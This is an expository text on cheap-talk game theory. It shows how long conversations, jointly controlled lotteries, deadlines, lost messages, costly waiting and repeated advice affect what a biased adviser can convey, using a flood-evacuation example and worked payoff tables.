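The valley has a continuous scale and smooth preferences, and the best action changes little between neighbouring states. Long conversations can matter far more in games with a few distinct states and actions, where payoffs follow no such order. The general theory starts from the form a single informative message must take.

In the slides *Fifty six years of cheap talk*, Forges gives the example of a job applicant who is equally likely to be creative or administrative by nature. The employer wants to assign a task that fits the applicant, who would prefer one that is challenging but not too challenging. Each cell lists the applicant's payoff first, then the employer's.

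| Task | Creative applicant | Administrative applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative, local | 7, 0 | 3, 5 |
| Administrative, exotic | 1, 3 | 5, 4 |
| Creative, exotic | 6, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Creative, local | 3, 5 | 9, 0 |

Full honesty fails here because each applicant would gain by claiming to be the other, but a noisy message works. The creative applicant says R with probability 3/4 and L otherwise, and the administrative applicant does the reverse. After L, the employer puts the chance of a creative applicant at 1/4, finds the two administrative tasks equally good, and assigns the local administrative task with probability 5/8. After R, the chance is 3/4, and the employer assigns the exotic creative task with probability 7/12 and the local creative task otherwise. A creative applicant then expects 4.75 after either message and an administrative one expects 3.75, so neither gains by switching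 messages.

The message moves the employer's belief from 1/2 to 1/4 or 3/4 but doesn't change each applicant's expected payoff, because an applicant who sometimes sends one message and sometimes another must find them equally good. A jointly controlled lottery leaves the belief unchanged but moves the payoffs, since the parties may go on to an outcome that is better or worse for the applicant.

A long conversation alternates these two kinds of step. At each step, the quantity that moves must, on average, equal its value before the step. A process whose expected next value always equals its present value is a martingale, and one that alternates in this way is a *dimartingale*. *Long Cheap Talk* (Aumann and Hart, 2003) uses dimartingales to describe every payoff that two people can reach by cheap talk when one of them is better informed. Those payoffs are the starting points of dimartingales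 that end where the decision maker acts with no further news. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, so it doesn't formally cover the valley.

*Long Persuasion Games* (Forges and Koessler, 2006) gives an example that includes every step. In its model, the adviser can also produce documents that prove the state, so the last step isn't cheap talk, but the calculation is the same. The two possible states are equally likely, and the conversation gives the adviser an expected payoff of 3 in each.

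| Point in the conversation | Belief in state 1 | Adviser's payoff in state 1 and state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/2 | 3 and 3 |
| After a reassuring first message, talk ends | 1/4 | 3 and 3 |
| After the other first message | 3/4 | 3 and 3 |
| Fair lottery ends the talk | 3/4 | 4 and 5 |
| Fair lottery lets the adviser go on | 3/4 | 2 and 1 |
| Adviser produces the document | 1 or 0 | 2 or 1 |

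If the adviser may speak only once, the best equilibrium gives the adviser 2 in each state, so the adviser does better with the longer conversation whatever the state. The decision maker would do better with immediate disclosure, which would give a payoff of 10, compared with 8.31 from the long conversation. In the valley, the two parties' average gains are always equal because their losses are squared, but this isn't true of long conversations in general.

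### Talk with no fixed end

In *Equilibria with Communication in a Job Market Example*, Forges (1990) constructs another game between an applicant and an employer. The employer decides whether to hire the applicant and for which position. The applicant's type is a taste for certain kinds of work, not how good a worker they are. Some outcomes of this game require two informative messages, and another requires a conversation with no deadline. In that equilibrium, the talk is certain to end eventually, but no number of rounds fixed in advance would be enough.

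This seems paradoxical, because a limit of a million rounds would almost never bind, but it has a geometric explanation. Aumann and Hart illustrated it with a figure known as the "four frogs", which Forges turned into an abstract game. At Aumann's suggestion, Forges later recast the game with an applicant and an employer to give the types and actions a concrete meaning. A simplified version of the figure tracks one belief and one payoff for the adviser. Suppose the conversation can stop only at four points, written as (belief, payoff): (0, 1), (2/3, 0), (1, 2) and (1/3, 3). It circles among four other points, and at each step it is equally likely to stop or move to the next one.

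| Belief and payoff now | Next step | Talk ends at | Talk goes on to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 and 1 | message | 0 and 1 | 2/3 and 1 |
| 2/3 and 1 | lottery | 2/3 and 0 | 2/3 and 2 |
| 2/3 and 2 | message | 1 and 2 | 1/3 and 2 |
| 1/3 and 2 | lottery | 1/3 and 3 | 1/3 and 1 |

Each message changes only the belief and each lottery changes only the payoff. At every step, the expected values of the next belief and payoff equal the current ones. The talk lasts two steps on average, with about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting more than twenty.

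If both parties know that some step is the last, both of its results must be stopping points. A message needs two stopping points with the same payoff, and a lottery needs two with the same belief, but no two of the four stopping points share a payoff or a belief. The last step is therefore impossible. The step before it then becomes the last and is impossible for the same reason, and so on back to the start. In a real game the decision maker can act at any belief, so the parties would still reach some other outcome. In Forges's game that outcome is much worse for the applicant, whatever the applicant's type.

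Forges reports that in a variant Simon published in 2002, both sides do better on average with unlimited talk than with any conversation of bounded length. But with straight talk in the valley, the advantage of unlimited talk over a conversation with a known end shrinks towards zero as rounds are added.

Building outcomes up from the end of the talk shows how the valley differs from the job market. The collection starts with every combination of belief and payoffs at which the decision maker could act at once. Each pass adds the combinations that one message or one lottery could turn into those already collected. In the example with documents, the collection stops growing after two passes. In the valley, for biases between 1/8 and 1/√8, straight talk adds something at every pass, but the amounts soon become negligible. With the four frogs, no two stopping points line up, so the collection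 never grows, yet unlimited talk reaches points outside it.

In *Extended Conversations in Sender-Receiver Games*, R. Vijay Krishna (2004; not Morgan's co-author) looked for games in which this last case cannot arise. He shows that in games with finitely many states and actions, if a geometric condition holds, the set of equilibrium payoffs stops changing after enough rounds. An algorithm can then compute the set, and unlimited talk adds nothing to it. Krishna relates the condition to *bi-convexity*. A set is bi-convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points that share a belief or share the payoffs. No two of the four frogs share either, so the set of four points is already bi-convex, and looking for such segments does not reveal the outcomes in the middle.

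### Where more rounds add nothing

Some advisers care only about what the person they advise does, whatever they themselves know. A salesperson on commission, for example, wants the customer to buy the most expensive model, whether or not it suits them. Forges describes Lipnowski and Ravid's finding that extra rounds of conversation don't raise the best payoff such an adviser can get with one message.

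One can see why by removing the lotteries from a long conversation. At each lottery, at least one result gives the adviser no less than the average, so the parties can skip the lottery and go straight to that result without changing the decision maker's belief. The adviser can then merge the remaining messages, which are all informative, into one. If some possible messages are now better for the adviser than others, the adviser can make them less informative until all are equally good. This proves only that the adviser does no worse with a single message, and Lipnowski and Ravid show that further rounds can still help the decision maker.

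Salamanca's example, which Forges works through, gives payoffs for this case. There are two states and four actions, and the adviser ranks the actions the same way in both states. With no talk, the adviser gets 0 and the decision maker gets 3.6. With one message, they get 2 and 3.8. (Forges prints 3.93 instead of 3.8, but the example's payoffs give 3.8.) Further talk cannot raise the adviser's payoff above 2, however long it lasts, but a mediator can raise the two payoffs to 2.5 and 4.1.

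In other games, neither unlimited talk nor a mediator helps. If nobody can produce documents in Forges and Koessler's example, the adviser in each state wants the decision maker to believe the other state is the true one, so the decision maker ignores all messages.

Extra rounds also don't help the decision maker when there are only two actions. Suppose the official has to evacuate the whole valley or nobody, and the bias is 1/4. The engineer prefers full evacuation whenever the state is above 1/4, while the official prefers it only above 1/2. The engineer can say which action they prefer in one message. The official does well to follow that advice, since the average state is 5/8 after "evacuate" and 1/8 after "stay".

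The official would like to know more, because the engineer calls for evacuation too readily when the state is between 1/4 and 1/2. But the engineer cares only about the probability of an evacuation. However many rounds there are, an engineer who sees a state above 1/4 will say whatever makes evacuation most likely, and one who sees a state below 1/4 will say whatever makes it least likely. An engineer who sees 0.3 therefore gets the same chance of evacuation as one who sees 0.9, even with a lottery or a mediator.

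## What a deadline does to the exchange

The case with a bias of 0.256 shows how each kind of time pressure affects a two-round conversation. The official's loss is 0.0833 with a single message, 0.0721 with two rounds and a fair lottery, and 0.0711 with the best lottery, which ends the conversation with probability 0.58. The figures below for the valley are new calculations from the model, except where a paper is named.

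### A deadline that both sides know

Suppose each call takes ten minutes and the buses must leave at six. If the engineer first rings at ten to six, there is time for only one message, and the whole gain of 0.0122 is lost. Ringing at twenty to six leaves time for two messages, which is enough to get the whole gain because the parties can say their lottery numbers during the first call. A third round would add only about 0.00002 at this sort of bias, so there is almost no benefit in starting earlier. With a bias of 1/12, the official would lose just 0.0023 by missing the second call.

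Having time for exactly two calls also preserves the meaning of "middle", because only one call remains after that message. An official who hears it knows only that the state lies between 0.058 and 0.982. On a range of that length, a bias of 0.256 is equivalent to a bias of 0.277 on the full scale. That is above 1/4, so one further message can convey nothing, but it is below 0.354, so two further rounds could convey something. If there were time for two more rounds, both parties would expect to gain from starting a new two-round conversation about the middle range. Engineers near the top of that range would then do better by saying "middle" than the original cuts assume, and those cuts would no longer hold.

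### Asking again after the lottery has ended the talk

The deadline at six gives no such protection after "extreme". If the lottery ends the talk at that point, the official faces an expected loss of 0.166, and one more honest message would remove nearly all of it. Ten minutes remain, so the official can call back, and the engineer would answer as honestly as in the planned second call.

If the engineer expects the official to call back, the conversation in effect never ends early, and the engineer no longer faces the risk that keeps them honest in the first message. The official would adjust the actions, but no new cuts could hold, because a conversation without that risk works like a single message. An official who can't resist asking again therefore gets the babbling loss.

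Blume and Sobel (1995), in *Communication-proof equilibria in cheap-talk games*, turned this worry into a formal test. An equilibrium is *communication-proof* if new opportunities to talk would not affect it. They divide the possible equilibria into good and bad ones so that no good equilibrium can destabilize another. The definition is deliberately circular, because an equilibrium is bad only if the parties would move from it to a good one. Blume and Sobel prove that communication-proof equilibria exist, and that they are efficient in a class of games where the parties' interests coincide. The two-round conversation in the valley looks weak by this standard, because it requires the parties to babble when an informative message is available.

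A decision maker can lose a lot by being unable to stop asking. *Durable Cheap Talk Equilibria* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2006) gives an example with three equally likely states. Each cell lists the adviser's payoff, then the decision maker's.

| State | Action A | Action B | Action C | Action D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4, 5 | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 2, 4 |
| b | 0, 0 | 4, 5 | 1, 3 | 2, 4 |
| c | 3, −3 | 3, −3 | 1, 3 | −1, −1 |

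With one message, the adviser can honestly say either "a or b", which leads to D, or "c", which leads to C. The decision maker gets 3.67 on average and the adviser 1.67. But if the conversation can continue, a decision maker who hears "a or b" will want to know which, and an adviser in either state will gladly say. An adviser in state c can foresee this and would claim "a or b" to get 3 from action A or B instead of 1 from C. The first message then loses its value, and the decision maker always chooses C. The decision maker's payoff falls to 3 and the adviser's to 1, so a deadline after one message would help both.

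In Baliga and Sjöström's other example, by contrast, being able to keep asking questions raises the decision maker's average payoff from 2 to 5. Further questions break up a vague answer that covers three of four states, and the threat of them removes the adviser's best excuse for vagueness. Both examples assume that people believe a statement when its speaker would have no reason to make it falsely. Without that assumption, babbling after the first message remains an equilibrium. Similarly, Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025) find that when the same two people face a series of new decisions, payoffs near the decision maker's best are possible in equilibrium but do not survive renegotiation.

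In the valley, the official needs the talks to end as soon as the draw goes against continuing them. The parties could arrange this by having a dispatcher watch the draw and, if it goes against further talk, send the buses immediately with no way to call them back. If the buses simply leave at six as scheduled, the temptation remains.

### An interruption at an unknown moment

A storm can end the talk without the parties arranging it. Suppose both know that the phone line has a 58% chance of failing between the first call and the second. The engineer then faces the same gamble as with the best lottery. If the line fails after "extreme", the official can't ask again and clears about a third of the valley, which is the average of the extreme states for this lottery. The loss is 0.0711, and neither party has to keep to a convention they regret.

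The odds of the weather are unlikely to be exactly right, but a range of other odds also works. The following results are for a bias of 0.256.

| Chance that the line fails | States reported as "extreme" | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.355 or less | none | 0.0833 |
| 0.40 | below 0.024 or above 0.997 | 0.0778 |
| 0.50 | below 0.058 or above 0.982 | 0.0721 |
| 0.58 | below 0.075 or above 0.967 | 0.0711 |
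| 0.80 | below 0.100 or above 0.925 | 0.0755 |
| 0.90 | below 0.105 or above 0.908 | 0.0792 |

A reliable line is worse than an unreliable one here. If the chance of failure is at most 0.355, too many engineers would risk saying "extreme", and the first message fails unless the parties add a lottery. Say the storm has a chance s of cutting the line and the parties want the talk to end with probability λ. Their lottery should then end it with probability

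(λ − s)/(1 − s).

This value is 0.475 when s = 0.20 and λ = 0.58. The temptation to ring back returns whenever the lottery ends the talk rather than the storm.

A lottery can't make up for a line that fails too often, because it can only end more conversations. But the gain declines slowly, and about a third of it remains even when the line has a 90% chance of failure. Redialling also helps. If each attempt fails independently with probability 0.9 and there is time for five attempts before the buses leave, the probability that all five fail is 0.59, which is almost ideal.

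The parties could also adjust the chance of failure by choosing how long to pause. If the line has a 2% chance of failing in each minute, it has a 58% chance of failing during a 43-minute pause. But an official who has just heard "extreme" would want to call immediately, so the pause again needs someone or something to enforce it.

The interruption must also be uncertain for the engineer. If a private forecast tells the engineer whether the line will hold, each engineer chooses among actions that are certain to follow, as with a single message. The official, who finds out before acting whether the line failed, can then learn nothing from the engineer, and the loss goes back to 0.0833. If only the official has the forecast, it does no harm, because the conditions at the cuts depend only on the engineer's estimate of the odds.

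The engineer must also be unable to fake a line failure. After "extreme", an engineer who has seen a tiny flood prefers the action the official takes when the line goes dead, so they would hang up and blame the storm. With the fair lottery's cuts, the line would then go dead for all of the low group but only half of the high group. The official's best action after a dead line would fall from 0.253 to 0.156, and the cuts would no longer hold.

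### Messages that may get lost

Ambiguous silence can also be useful. Blume and colleagues study a single message that sometimes goes astray, where the decision maker can't tell whether the adviser sent it. Their best design for a bias of 0.256 looks like this in the valley:

1. The engineer calls only if the state is above 0.163, and the call means "high".
2. With probability 0.104 the call doesn't get through, and the official's phone never rings.
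3. If the phone rings, the official takes the action 0.581. If it stays silent, the official takes the action 0.256.

Silence occurs a quarter of the time. About two thirds of the silences come from small floods and the rest from lost calls. The lost calls raise the average state behind a silence to 0.256, which is exactly the action an engineer who sees no flood wants. An engineer at the cut wants 0.419, midway between the two actions, so calling honestly is an equilibrium. The lost calls have the same effect as the neutral dispatcher who passed on some "high" reports as "low".

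The loss is 0.0635, or b(1 − b)/3, the lowest any mediator can reach. So one unreliable message does better than two reliable rounds with the best lottery, and it takes less time. The loss rises only to 0.0717 if 1% of calls go astray, and to 0.0727 if half do. Blume and colleagues prove that when the bias is between 1/4 and 1/2, any chance of error strictly between 0 and 1 allows a better equilibrium than reliable messages do.

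They trace the idea to an example by Myerson with a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time. The sender releases it in one of two states. If the pigeon always arrived, its absence would prove that the other state was true. The receiver would then take an action the sender dislikes so much that the sender would release the pigeon in both states to avoid it. Because the pigeon often gets lost, its absence proves little, and the receiver takes a compromise action the sender can accept.

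Krishna and Morgan's two-round conversation relies on the adviser's dislike of an uncertain outcome. Blume and colleagues show that noise can help even when losses grow in proportion to the distance from the ideal action, so that the adviser doesn't mind uncertainty in itself. Noise works by bringing the official's response to silence closer to what the low engineers want.

At a bias of 1/10, Blume and colleagues find that an error rate of 1/126 lowers the loss from 0.0308 to 0.0300. The errors make finer intervals possible, which reduces the loss by 0.0028, but lost messages and the official's doubts about the ones that arrive add back about 0.002.

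The loss stays lower only if the official can't find out whether the engineer tried to call. If the phone reported missed calls, or if the official could ring back and ask, the loss would return to 0.0833. A deadline that leaves no time to ring back therefore helps here too.

### When delay is costly only for the official

Now suppose the line is sound and nothing forces the conversation to end, but the official loses d with each extra round as the water rises. The engineer loses nothing by waiting.

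With the fair lottery's cuts, the last message splits the "extreme" states into two groups whose midpoints are 0.962 apart. The low group makes up 77% of them and the high group 23%, so the split removes a variance of

0.77 × 0.23 × 0.962² ≈ 0.166.

The unrounded shares give a threshold of 0.1657. The official should wait for the message if d is below this threshold, and otherwise send the buses immediately after "extreme".

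Because the second message comes in only about 4% of conversations, even a large penalty for waiting adds little to the official's average loss. If d is 0.10, the expected loss from delay is 0.0038, and the official's total loss is 0.0759. When d is just below the threshold of 0.166, the total is 0.0784. Just above it, the engineer knows that the official will never wait, so the first message no longer informs the official, and the total jumps to 0.0833. The official then loses more from being known to be impatient than from the delay itself.

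At the threshold, the official is equally well off acting or waiting, so the official can decide by tossing a coin privately. The engineer faces the same odds as before, and the official has no reason to regret the result. The parties therefore don't need the jointly controlled lottery or a convention against ringing back.

The threshold depends on the set of cuts. The last message is worth about 0.096 when the stopping probability is 0.40 and about 0.204 when it is 0.80. For any waiting cost between roughly 0.03 and 0.20, there is therefore some equilibrium in which the official is willing to end the talk at random. Below that range, the official always wants to ask again.

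### When the engineer pays too

Let the engineer also lose an amount k if the decision waits for a second message. Saying "extreme" now carries an extra expected cost of (1 − λ)k, because the talk goes on with probability 1 − λ. Saying "middle" carries none. With x and z for the lower and upper cuts, and m and p for the actions after "middle" and after an interrupted "extreme", the conditions become

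at x: (m − x − b)² = λ(p − x − b)² + (1 − λ)[(x/2 − x − b)² + k]

at z: (m − z − b)² = λ(p − z − b)² + (1 − λ)[((1 + z)/2 − z − b)² + k].

Engineers near either cut switch to "middle", so both extreme groups shrink. With a fair lottery and k = 0.01, the lower cut moves from 0.058 to 0.047 and the upper from 0.982 to 0.985. The official's loss, excluding any delay penalty the official bears, rises from 0.0721 to 0.0741. The engineer incurs a delay penalty in less than 4% of conversations, yet it removes about a sixth of the gain.

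The cost at which the conversation fails comes from letting the two extreme groups shrink to nothing, as Chen and colleagues do to find the limit of 1/√8. With k included, the smallest stopping probability that can support the conversation is

λ = 4b²/(1 − 4b² − 4k).

At a bias of 0.256, this threshold is 0.355 when waiting carries no penalty (k = 0). It rises to 1/2 at k = 0.053, where a fair lottery stops working, and to 1 at k = 0.119, where no lottery works. The penalty also lowers the largest bias for which talk can help from √(1/8) to √((1 − 4k)/8).

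The engineer's impatience can therefore end the conversation at a lower cost than the official's. Raising the stopping probability helps up to a point, because the engineer waits less often, but it also makes the useful second message rarer.

### Waiting as a signal

In that calculation, the lottery determined whether the engineer had to wait. If engineers can instead choose how long to wait before reporting, and the official can see the delay, its length may convey information. *Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Austen-Smith and Banks, 2000) extends the Crawford–Sobel model by letting the adviser visibly give up something of value as well as talk. Economists call this *burning money* because the sacrifice benefits nobody directly.

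Suppose the engineer either calls at once, which means "low", or waits at a cost w and then calls, which means "high". Adding w to the usual condition at the cut gives

c = 1/2 − 2b + 2w.

With w = 0, this is the cut for a single message. At a bias of 0.256, the cut is above zero once w exceeds 0.006, so even a short wait that carries a penalty can convey something that words without a penalty can't. With w = 0.10, the cut is at 0.188 and the official's loss is 0.0452, lower than with any mediator.

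The better decision lowers the engineer's expected loss by 0.038, but waiting adds 0.081. At this bias, the expected loss from waiting is more than twice the reduction from the better decision, however long the wait is.

If the engineer can choose from a longer range of waits, the choice can reveal the exact state. *A Note On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik 2005) corrects an error in Austen-Smith and Banks's main theorem but confirms that full revelation is an equilibrium outcome. In the valley, the loss from waiting must rise with the reported state at the rate 2b, so that the engineer loses as much from the extra wait as they gain by claiming a slightly larger flood. An engineer who sees a state of 1 must lose 0.512 by waiting, and the average loss from waiting is 0.256. The official then makes no mistakes, but the engineer's total expected loss is 0.322, more than double the 0.149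 under babbling.

Kartik also proves that, apart from borderline cases, burning money can make plain talk informative only if plain talk could be informative on its own. So at a bias of 0.256, words don't help distinguish between engineers who have waited equally long. A hard deadline limits how much an engineer can burn by waiting, and Kartik shows that as this limit shrinks towards zero, the equilibria approach those of plain talk.

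An engineer who could pick the equilibrium beforehand would not choose to wait. Karamychev and Visser (2011), in *An Optimal Signaling Equilibrium*, work out the adviser's best combination of words and burned money for the same payoffs and uniform state. That combination includes burned money only if plain talk already supports at least three intervals, and never enough to reveal the state exactly. They also describe a laboratory experiment by de Haan and colleagues in which advisers strongly preferred free messages too, but turned to burning money as interests grew further apart, which is where the best equilibrium avoids it.

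Unlike burning money, waiting usually hurts the official too. With the single wait above, the official gains only if delay hurts the official less than half as much as it hurts the engineer. An engineer with an upward bias has to prove that the flood is large, so the longest waits come before the worst floods.

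## Advice spread over several decisions

In the cases so far, the official makes a single decision after talking with the engineer, however long they talk. But an official can also issue an evacuation order at noon and revise it every hour as the engineer reports again. Golosov and colleagues study advice in which an action follows every message. The state stays the same throughout, and each party's total loss is the sum of its losses from all the actions. The decision maker sees those losses only at the end, since otherwise the first one would reveal the state. The piano teacher with a bias of 0.256 is their two-action example. For smaller biases, they prove that the adviser can reveal the exact state, which no amount of talk before a single decision can achieve.

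Dividing the scale into ever finer intervals would not fully reveal the state. After the last division, the official takes the same action for the rest of the game, so the engineer faces the same choice as with a single message, which can't separate neighbouring states. If the bias is 1/4 or more, messages that divide the scale into intervals convey no information, however many decisions there are.

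### An adviser who cares only about the next action

Suppose there are two orders, and the engineer cares only about the first. Golosov and colleagues let engineers who see widely separated states send the same message. For each number ε between 0 and 1/8, one message covers the four states

1/8 − ε, 3/8 + ε, 1/2 + ε and 1 − ε.

The remaining states form pairs, 1/8 + ε and 7/8 − ε, with ε between 0 and 1/4. Each of these groups averages 1/2, so the official's first action is 0.5 whatever the message. The engineer therefore has no reason to prefer one message to another and is willing to send the correct one.

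Before the second order, the official knows that the state is one of two or four exact values, such as 1/16, 7/16, 9/16 and 15/16 when ε = 1/16. If the bias b is 1/20, an engineer who sees 7/16 wants 0.4875. Reporting 7/16 misses that by 0.05, while claiming 9/16 would miss it by 0.075. In general, an engineer gains from claiming a higher state only if it is less than 2b above the true one. The closest states in any group are 1/8 apart, so the engineer tells the truth whenever b is below 1/16. Golosov and colleagues call a set of states with this property a *separable group*.

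The scheme gives the official the truth for the second order, but the first order is no better than under babbling. At b = 1/20, the scheme's total loss is 0.0833, compared with 0.0318 when the official acts twice on one ordinary message. The scheme is better only if the second order matters more than about 4.2 times as much as the first, as it might if the first stands for ten minutes and the second for an hour.

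It also fails if the engineer cares at all about the second order. With b = 1/16, an engineer who sees 3/8 wants 7/16. They can join the group that contains 7/16 and then claim to have seen 7/16. This leaves the first action at 0.5 and makes the second exactly what the engineer wants.

### Early orders that make exaggeration costly

For a patient engineer, the early orders must differ between groups, so that joining the wrong group costs as much at first as it gains later. Suppose an honest engineer who sees θ gets an early order u(θ) for n periods and then the order θ for m periods. By posing as someone who has seen a slightly higher state, θ + ε, the engineer brings the later orders closer to what they want and saves about 2bε in each of the m periods. The early order changes too, which adds about 2(u(θ) − θ − b)u′(θ)ε in each of the n periods. The two balance if

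n · u′(θ) · (u(θ) − θ − b) = m · b.

The right-hand side is positive, so an early order that rises with the state must already be larger than the engineer wants. For a bias of about 1/61, Golosov and colleagues plot early orders between roughly 0.8 and 1.1 in every state. Even an engineer who has seen no flood recommends clearing most of the valley, which is far more than this engineer wants. The engineer therefore has no reason to exaggerate, since that would enlarge the order further.

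The condition above only stops small lies. To stop large ones as well, the construction needs two different early orders and a scale divided into at least four intervals. The groups are now pairs of partners. Putting b = 1/61 into the published formulas gives a version with seven periods:

- States below 0.81 have partners between 0.94 and 0.97, and the engineer reveals which partner is the true state after two periods.
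- States between 0.81 and 0.94 have partners above 0.97, and the truth comes just before the end of the fifth period.

### The threat that keeps the official obedient

An official who knows that the state is either 0.60 or 0.95 would rather order something in between than follow the engineer's early recommendation of about 0.94. Golosov and colleagues solve this with a *trigger strategy*, in which one departure sets off a lasting punishment. If the official ever refuses a recommendation, the engineer babbles from then on, and the official never learns which of the two is the true state. Golosov and colleagues believe, but do not prove, that a patient adviser's early recommendations can never match what the decision maker would choose anyway.

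The threat is weak when the two states in a pair are close together, because learning which one is true is then worth little. An official who knew that they faced such a pair would refuse the early advice. When the true state is in a close pair, the engineers therefore start with the same recommendation they would give for a wider pair. The official initially considers all four states possible, and the chance of facing the wider pair makes the advice worth following.

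### What the two theorems cover

The first theorem of Golosov and colleagues concerns two fully patient parties with squared losses. For any bias up to 1/61, a fully revealing equilibrium exists for some prior distributions of the state, provided there are enough periods.

The restriction on priors is severe, and their construction fails on the uniform scale used for the valley. In the seven-period version with partners 0.60 and 0.95, the official would put odds of about 21 to 1 on 0.60, because the low states cover most of the scale and are paired with high states from a narrow band near the top. Obeying would bring a total expected loss of about 0.23 before the official learned the truth. Clearing 61% of the valley for all seven periods, without ever learning the truth, would bring a loss of only 0.04, so the official would refuse to obey. The scheme needs a prior under which high states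 are common enough to leave the official in real doubt about which partner is the true state. According to Golosov and colleagues, a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 on each partner is enough for the widely separated pairs.

Golosov and colleagues' second theorem covers far more cases, but it assumes that the engineer is impatient, the official is very patient, orders can change at any moment, and the game lasts long enough. A fully revealing equilibrium then exists for any bias below 1/16 and for nearly any prior, including the uniform one. The official's average loss falls to zero as the official becomes perfectly patient and the horizon grows. An engineer who cares little about later orders needs little discouragement from exaggerating, so the bad early orders do not have to last long. Golosov and colleagues suggest that this may be one more reason to hire consultants instead of permanent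 advisers.

### How much time the scheme needs

In the basic version, the decision maker learns the truth within five periods. The parties can fill a longer horizon by babbling first or by stretching every phase in proportion, but both delay when the decision maker learns the truth.

Golosov and colleagues show that if orders can change at any moment, the scheme fits a horizon of any length, for the same biases and priors as in the first theorem, provided the official is at least as patient as the engineer. They move the times at which orders change so that each phase keeps its share of the engineer's total loss. An exchange that works over seven days would therefore also work over seven minutes, as long as several orders take effect and each lasts long enough, relative to the others, for the engineer to care about it. Seven more minutes of talk before a single order would not have the same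 effect.

The result also applies to some random deadlines, because discounting the future at a constant rate is mathematically the same as facing a constant risk that everything ends. If a dam failure could make all further orders pointless at any moment, and both parties assign it the same probability, the scheme still works. A storm that only cuts the phone line is different, because the official keeps issuing orders without the engineer's help.

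Adding accurate orders at the end gives engineers more to gain from exaggerating, so the early orders must move further from what anyone wants. In the equation above, a larger m on the right requires a larger distortion on the left. When the two parties are equally patient, adding periods at the end therefore does not bring the official close to the ideal of knowing the state from the start.

Golosov and colleagues remark that if the official cares only about the final order, their construction works for any prior and any bias below 1/16, and gives the official the best possible outcome. But the early orders must still hurt the engineer. On a uniform scale with b = 1/61, the engineer's expected loss over the seven periods is about 0.5, compared with 0.04 if the official acted seven times on one ordinary message. An engineer who could choose the procedure beforehand would refuse this one.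 It is also hard to think of real interim orders that matter so much to the engineer and not at all to the official. A drill or a draft order would not matter to the official, but it would hardly matter to the engineer either.

Golosov and colleagues call their equilibria complex and do not suggest that anyone communicates this way. They wanted to find out whether full revelation was possible, and had expected to prove that it was not. The construction works only if the engineer names the right pair out of a continuum, the official knows the bias, and the phases have almost exactly the right relative lengths. Golosov and colleagues leave open which other kinds of preferences would allow full revelation.

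### A new state for each decision

An engineer may also advise on one flood after another, so each decision concerns a new state. *Dynamic Sender-Receiver Games* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2012) studies patient parties in an endless series of such decisions. In a version of the paper's example, each flood is equally likely to be mild or severe, and the engineer prefers a large evacuation in both cases. The table gives the engineer's payoffs.

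| | Small evacuation | Large evacuation |
|---|---|---|
| Mild flood | 1.5 | 2 |
| Severe flood | 1 | 2 |

With only one flood, the engineer would say whatever leads to a large evacuation, so the official ignores the message and always orders one. The official's average payoff is then 1, compared with 1.5 if the engineer reported honestly.

Over many floods, the official can impose a quota. In each block of, say, 100 floods, the official follows the reports until the engineer has given one of them, "mild" or "severe", 50 times. For the rest of the block, the official ignores the engineer and orders whichever evacuation size has been ordered fewer than 50 times. The engineer cannot affect how many large evacuations there are, only which floods get them. A small evacuation instead of a large one lowers the engineer's payoff by 1 in a severe flood but by only 0.5 in a mild one, so the engineer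 does best to report honestly nearly all the time. The engineer's average payoff is then close to 1.75, less than the 2 they would get if the official ignored them.

The official might be tempted to order a large evacuation when the quota calls for a small one, but the engineer would see the order and babble from then on. Renault and colleagues show more generally that patient parties can sustain an outcome if the decision maker does at least as well as under babbling, and if honesty is the adviser's best choice among all ways of reporting that match the true long-run frequencies.

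The shortest version of the quota uses blocks of two floods. The official follows the first report, then orders the opposite evacuation for the second flood, whatever the engineer says. An engineer who calls a mild flood severe gains 0.5 now and loses 0.75 on average next time. Lying therefore leaves the engineer worse off if the next flood counts for more than two thirds as much as the present one. For the official to accept a small evacuation on the second flood without any information, the next flood must count for slightly more, about 0.73 times as much as the present one.

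A hard deadline does great damage here. If both parties know which flood will be their last, the official will order a large evacuation for it whatever the engineer says, so neither party can use that flood to reward or punish the other. The same holds for the flood before it, and so on back to the first. The scheme of Golosov and colleagues avoids this problem because its state does not change. When the last phase begins, the official is choosing between two distant states, and the engineer wants to tell the truth without further threat. A random deadline does much less harm to the quota. With blocks of two, the parties can keep to the quota as long as each flood has at most about a 27% chance of being the last, if they do not discount the future for any other reason.

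The engineer may never find out what the official did with the advice, just as a doctor may not know whether a patient takes a prescribed drug. *Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback* (Jain, 2026) shows that quotas on messages can still discipline such an adviser. If the adviser's preferences don't depend on the state, the adviser can do as well as if they had publicly committed to a reporting rule in advance. This result depends on how strictly one defines equilibrium. Jain allows each party to pass up very small gains, whereas Kuvalekar, Lipnowski and Ramos (2022) required exact best responses at every point and found that an adviser with such preferences gains nothing from repetition.

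### Punishments that both sides would rather skip

Babbling for ever hurts both the engineer and the official, so after a breach both would gain by agreeing to forget it. If they expect to do so, the threat of babbling no longer deters a breach. In *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, Kivinen and Kuzmics (2026) examine this problem for an endless series of new decisions, where the true state is revealed after each one. They allow only punishments that at least one party would refuse to cancel.

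The official then does best with a compromise in which the engineer reports honestly and the official always moves the order somewhat towards what the engineer wants. A larger bias makes this compromise worse for the official, but it remains better for the official than babbling even when the bias is extremely large.

The official may lose very little from the compromise. For b = 1/12, under the conditions of Kivinen and Kuzmics, patient parties can add only about 0.027 to every order, so the official loses 0.0007 per decision, against 0.0255 in the best two-round conversation. If the engineer lies, the official can punish them by refusing for a while to clear more than about 87% of the valley. This hurts the engineer, who wants large evacuations, but the official loses no more than under the usual compromise and so has no reason to end the punishment early. At this bias, a continuing relationship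 helps far more than a second round of talk, provided that the parties expect to go on working together and can check old advice against what happened.

A decision maker who can make a binding promise doesn't have to worry about renegotiation. *Keeping Experts Honest* (Fonseca, 2023) considers a funding agency that asks the same reviewer about a new project in each period. The reviewer has an imperfect signal of the project's quality and wants projects funded whether or not they are good. The agency's best rule is to follow the reviewer's advice but, each time a funded project turns out badly, to end all funding permanently with a fixed probability. That probability is just high enough to keep the reviewer honest about bad signals.

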